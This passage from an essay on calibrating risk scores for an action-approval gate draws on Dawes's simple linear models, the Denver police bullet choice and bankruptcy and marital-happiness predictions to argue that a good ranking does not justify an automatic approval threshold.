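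Explicit numbers also give people something definite to dispute, which a reviewer's hunch does not. In 1974, Denver's police wanted a new bullet, and the public argued about particular bullets, with both sides citing ballistics experts. The researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman got the policymakers to name their criteria, which were stopping an attacker, not causing serious injury and not endangering bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on these criteria. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers made them equal. The resulting bullet stopped attackers better than the old one and was less likely to injure, and everyone accepted it. Similarly, a reader can find the mistakes in the Knight Capital example only because Srivastava and Sah printed every number.

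### Why a good ranking doesn't justify a threshold

Two critics objected in 1978 that correlations ignore how much harm each kind of error does. Dawes replied that most social choices are comparative. A university with 20 places needs only a good ranking to pick the best 20 applicants. The Denver police also had to choose one bullet from a list.

A gate usually receives requests one at a time, not as a list, and must decide whether each one is too risky, however it compares with the others. Suppose three deletions have risks of 0.02%, 0.1% and 0.3%. With the threshold of 0.249% from the table-deletion example, the gate denies only the third. If a bad prior makes every estimate ten times too high, the gate also denies the second. Dawes's correlations can't detect this error, because the order of the estimates and their correlation with outcomes stay the same.

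The same limit applies to his evidence on bankruptcy. Loan officers who had to pick which 30 of 60 firms would fail within three years classified 74% of the firms correctly. Ranking the firms by the ratio of assets to liabilities classified 80% correctly. But everyone knew in advance that exactly half of the firms would fail. An operator doesn't know how many of tomorrow's requests will be harmful, just as a bank doesn't know how many of next year's borrowers will fail.

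Hand-set scores are therefore safer for deciding what a reviewer looks at first than for approving actions automatically. A threshold can be added later, once there are outcomes to set it with, as happened with Dawes's most famous formula. The formula subtracts how often a couple argues from how often they have sex, and predicts that they are happy unless the result is below zero. In the first study, this prediction was right for 40 of 42 couples. The result was below zero for all 12 unhappy couples and for 2 of the 30 happy ones.

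Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, warns researchers to ask couples how happy they are before the counting starts, because the totals can change the answer. One woman looked at her totals and decided to divorce. For the same reason, whoever labels a gate's past decisions as harmful or harmless should do so before seeing the scores.
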